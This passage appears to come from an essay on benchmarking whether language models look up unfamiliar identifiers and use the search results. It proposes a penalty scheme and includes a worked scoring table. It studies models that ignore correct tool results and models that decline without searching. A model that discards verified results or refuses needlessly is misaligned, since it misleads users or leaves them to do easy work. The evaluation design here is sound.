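A model with a search tool should usually look up an identifier it doesn't know. A question needs a lookup if the model gets it wrong when forced to answer from memory. The verification rate is the share of these questions on which the model does a lookup before responding.

A lookup helps only if the model uses the result. Suppose the tool returns the right identifier in 63 of those 70 cases, and the model gives a different one in 9 of those 63. The model then did not use 14% of the correct results.

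A model that abstains well without tools may also use tools well. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but good calibration could work well with tools, because they can pass on the questions they cannot answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of their questions correctly but gave wrong answers to 26% of the rest. They warn that badly calibrated models call tools needlessly and ignore them when needed. They did not test this, since their benchmark allows no tools. Artificial Analysis now includes When2Call, NVIDIA's test of tool calling, in a separate index, but that test is not specific to identifiers.

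### Scoring needless refusals and ignored results

When the model has no tools, the threshold rule already penalizes a needless refusal, because the model gives up the point it would have earned by answering. For nonexistent and ambiguous targets, the rule should be changed to give 1 point for saying that the target does not exist or asking which one the user means, since those are the right answers. A plain "I don't know" should earn 0.

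With a tool, a model that declines without trying it has left the user to do an easy search. A penalty of 0.25 points would discourage this, but it would also make guessing more attractive. With an error still costing 3 points, it would pay to guess at any probability above 69%. To keep the threshold at *t* when abstaining costs *b*, an error has to cost

(*t* + *b*)/(1 − *t*),

which is 4 points for *t* = 0.75 and *b* = 0.25.

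If the extra penalty applied only to ignored search results, a model could avoid it by never searching. The higher penalty of 4 points should therefore apply to every error that a search would have prevented, whether the model ignored the result or never searched. If a search doesn't find the answer, a model loses the usual 3 points for an error and none for abstaining. Departing from a search result should not count as an error in itself, since results can be wrong. For example, Perplexity's top link for Wells Fargo led to an imitation.

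Here is how this works for the 100 questions in the lookup example, assuming a search would have settled the 30 that the model did not look up.

| What the model did | Questions | Points each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right identifier and gave it | 54 | 1 | 54 |
| Found the right identifier and gave another | 9 | −4 | −36 |
| Found nothing useful and abstained | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Found nothing useful and guessed wrong | 3 | −3 | −9 |
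| Did not search and gave a wrong identifier | 18 | −4 | −72 |
| Did not search and abstained | 12 | −0.25 | −3 |
| All questions | 100 | | −66 |

The model would have gained 45 points if it had used the results it ignored. It could have gained up to 90 by searching instead of guessing on the 18 questions it got wrong without a lookup.

Deducting a small amount for each search would discourage needless ones. If a search always settles the question and the deduction is 0.02 points, a model should answer from memory only when its confidence is above 99.6%. That threshold seems right for an install command, where a search takes seconds and an error can compromise a computer. If searches are slow or expensive, the tester can deduct more. With a deduction of 0.5 points, the model should answer from memory when its confidence is above 90%.
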